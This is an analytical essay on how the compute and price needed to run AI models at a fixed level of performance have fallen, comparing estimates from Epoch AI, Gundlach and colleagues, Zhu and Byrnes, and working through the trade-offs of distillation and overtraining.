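Counting tokens without knowing the size of the model can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was roughly three times as expensive. If GPT-5.2 uses more compute per token, the compute saving is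 smaller than 8.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price difference reflects compute.

### What a price contains

Most closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, have the same problem, so analysts use prices in place of operations. A rough breakdown of a price is

$$\text{price per task} = \frac{C \times h}{u} \times m$$

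where $C$ is the running compute, $h$ is the hardware cost of one operation on a chip working at full speed, $u$ is the share of that speed the provider achieves (its utilisation), and $m$ is the ratio of price to cost. Competition pushes $m$ down.

Suppose the price of a task falls tenfold. Over the same period, hardware becomes 30% cheaper, utilisation rises from 30% to 40%, and competition cuts the price from 2 times the cost to 1.25 times. These changes lower the price by factors of 1.43, 1.33 and 1.6, or about 3 together. The remaining factor of 3.3 is the saving in compute.

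Two tokens that take the same number of operations can also have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding-agent runs at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending. These shares imply that writing a token costs five times as much as reading a new one, although the simple rule gives both the same compute. A likely reason is that a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, which leaves much of the chip idle. Another 90% of the tokens were text the system had already processed and stored. Each of these cost a fiftieth as much as an output token, because the provider can skip most of the calculation.

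### The price of a given score

Gundlach, who led the experiments with LSTMs and transformers, also led a study of prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + b \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + c\,t$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction and $t$ is the date in years. The price of a given score falls by a factor of $e^{-c}$ a year. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

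| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Practice problems for AIME, a mathematics contest | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

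The brackets show 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, and the last as roughly 3-fold algorithmic progress per year. They included only open models because anyone can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips.

To remove hardware gains, they divided by 1.43, which corresponds to costs falling by 30% a year. But the title of the source they cite gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate for science questions from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

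The choice of models matters far more. With every open model included, the last column would be 0.85 for science questions and 1.9 for mathematics. A factor below 1 means that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers optimise many models for other goals, such as speed, which is a good reason to compare only the best models, just as a chess comparison should use the best engines of each period. But this selection also builds some decline into the result, because a new model enters the sample only if it improves on earlier ones in price or score. The threefold saving is best read as a rate for the most cost-effective models, not for a typical one.

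The estimate still includes changes in utilisation, the share of a chip's full speed that a provider achieves. Better software can raise utilisation without reducing the number of operations. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a provider at 40% can gain a factor of 2.5 at most.

As with training compute, the rate depends on the level of performance used as the reference. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest. But the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each new record took larger models or longer reasoning.

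### Prices per token

Epoch AI reported much faster declines in the price per token. For each of several score levels on six benchmarks, its analysts found the cheapest model that reached that score at each date and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.50 dollars per million tokens in March 2023 to 0.12 dollars in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a factor of 27 a year, while the line fitted to all six prices gives 40.

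Some of the fastest rates come from short periods. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions fell from $6 to $0.18 between June 2024 and February 2025. This 33-fold fall in under eight months is equivalent to about 260-fold a year, but the annual figure is an extrapolation based on four models.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write so many tokens that they can have a low price per token and still a high price per task. For the models it did include, the cost of a whole evaluation fell about as fast as the price per token in most cases. Where the two differed most, the evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price 400-fold. Token counts therefore explain little of the gap between Epoch AI's estimates and the 5- to 10-fold fall a year that *The Price of Progress* reports, unless reasoning models account for it.

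Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the earliest years, which their data don't cover. This doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's analysis, where excluding data from before 2024 raised the median decline from 50 times a year to 200 times a year. However, that analysis ends in February 2025, and prices may have fallen more slowly since. In its 2026 article on inference costs, Epoch AI describes its per-token analysis as less than ideal evidence and puts the trend very roughly at 5 to 10 times a year.

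Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one capability score and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by a factor of 1.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The decline is slower partly because the estimate uses all the models on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest. But even the lowest price among highly capable models fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year. All of the decline in Zhu's main estimate came in 2025, with no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

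The prices of models that stayed on sale fell by 7% a year. Almost all of the measured decline came from new models that offered more capability per dollar. If hardware costs fell by around 30%, the list price of an existing model is a poor guide to what it now costs to run. List prices also omit private discounts, so the prices customers paid may have moved differently.

Zhu's rate also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the yearly factor from 1.7 to 1.4, with an interval wide enough to include no decline. The regression uses the distances between models on that scale as well as their order, so it lacks the main advantage of comparing two systems at exactly the same score.

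### Prices per completed task

A user who pays for finished work cares about the price per task. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of evaluations, and got three different trends:

| Method | Period | Change in price per task, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | Rise of 36% |
| Overlapping 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | Rise of 120% |
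| Overlapping 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | Fall of 38% |

All three intervals are consistent with no change. The first version of the paper concluded that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. One problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that savings in the compute needed to run models have ended. Zhu cites a newer Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, who look for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's data on token use cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, so the data can't be used to confirm or contradict that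 estimate.

### Savings from distillation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold yearly saving and proposes that distillation is its main cause. As developers' largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their output, which pass performance levels that once required a much bigger model.

Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis, without a measurement, and says he is far from an expert on the subject. It would fit the faster price declines at high scores, which Gundlach and colleagues think may reflect distillation or mixture-of-experts. But small models don't account for all the savings, since developers have also trained models to reason more concisely. For example, Epoch AI says Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

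Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings from distillation. According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. A distilled model may therefore perform worse in real use than another model with the same score, and part of the apparent saving would then come from accepting a worse model.

When a small model learns from a larger one, whether to count the larger model's training compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, which learned from BERT, has 40% fewer parameters. If the compute needed to run it falls in proportion, each use of DistilBERT takes 1.7 times less compute than BERT. Its training compute is 3% of BERT's, but 103% if the estimate includes BERT's own training.

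An estimate of the compute needed to build such a small model independently has to include all of BERT's training, but an estimate of the compute needed only to run it can leave that training out. If a developer would have trained the large model anyway, the only extra compute is what it takes to train the small model and generate its training examples.

For a forecaster, it matters more whether the large models keep improving. If Byrnes is right and developers stopped training better large models, small models could keep catching up for a while, but this source of savings would eventually run out. It would then be a mistake to assume that running compute would keep falling threefold a year after training compute stopped growing.

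### Exchanging training compute for running compute

Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by overtraining, which means training a small model on much more text than would make the best use of the training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that distillation and overtraining can cut running compute about tenfold if developers use 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

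This is worthwhile only if people use the model enough. Let $T$ be the training compute and $R$ the running compute per task, for a large model and an overtrained small one. The small model uses less compute in total once the number of tasks exceeds

$$\frac{T_{\text{small}} - T_{\text{large}}}{R_{\text{large}} - R_{\text{small}}}$$

Suppose the large model takes $10^{24}$ operations to train and $10^{15}$ per task, and the small one takes $10^{14}$ per task. If the small model takes ten times as much compute to train as the large one, it uses less compute in total only after 10 billion tasks. If it takes 100 times as much, it uses less only after 110 billion tasks.

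A developer who expects more customers will choose a smaller model and train it for longer, even if methods haven't changed. If this cuts the compute needed to run the model on each task tenfold, anyone comparing running compute alone would mistake the saving for algorithmic progress. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing models with similar training compute as well as the same score.

Reasoning models make the opposite exchange, since they improve their answers by using more tokens. Suppose training a model to reason raises its score as much as ten times the original training compute would. *The Price of Progress* assumes that a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute would be about 3.2 times as large and need about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The reasoning model needs less running compute than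 this larger model only if it uses fewer than 3.2 times as many tokens. If it uses ten times as many, it needs about three times the larger model's running compute, despite the tenfold saving in training compute.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has estimated the exchange rate between running compute and compute for reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, he used two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME problems, 100 times the running compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the second slope to be half the first, so matching a 100-fold increase in running compute would require 10,000 times the training compute. Calculating the ratio of the slopes from these accuracies gives about 4,300 times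 instead.

Neither number is reliable, because OpenAI removed the values from the compute axes and the graphs have few points. The exchange rate can also change with the training method. Epoch AI cites a smaller experiment in which performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under one reinforcement learning method as under another. If OpenAI's training has improved that much since o1, using 100 times the training compute would now improve performance about as much as using 100 times the compute to run the model.
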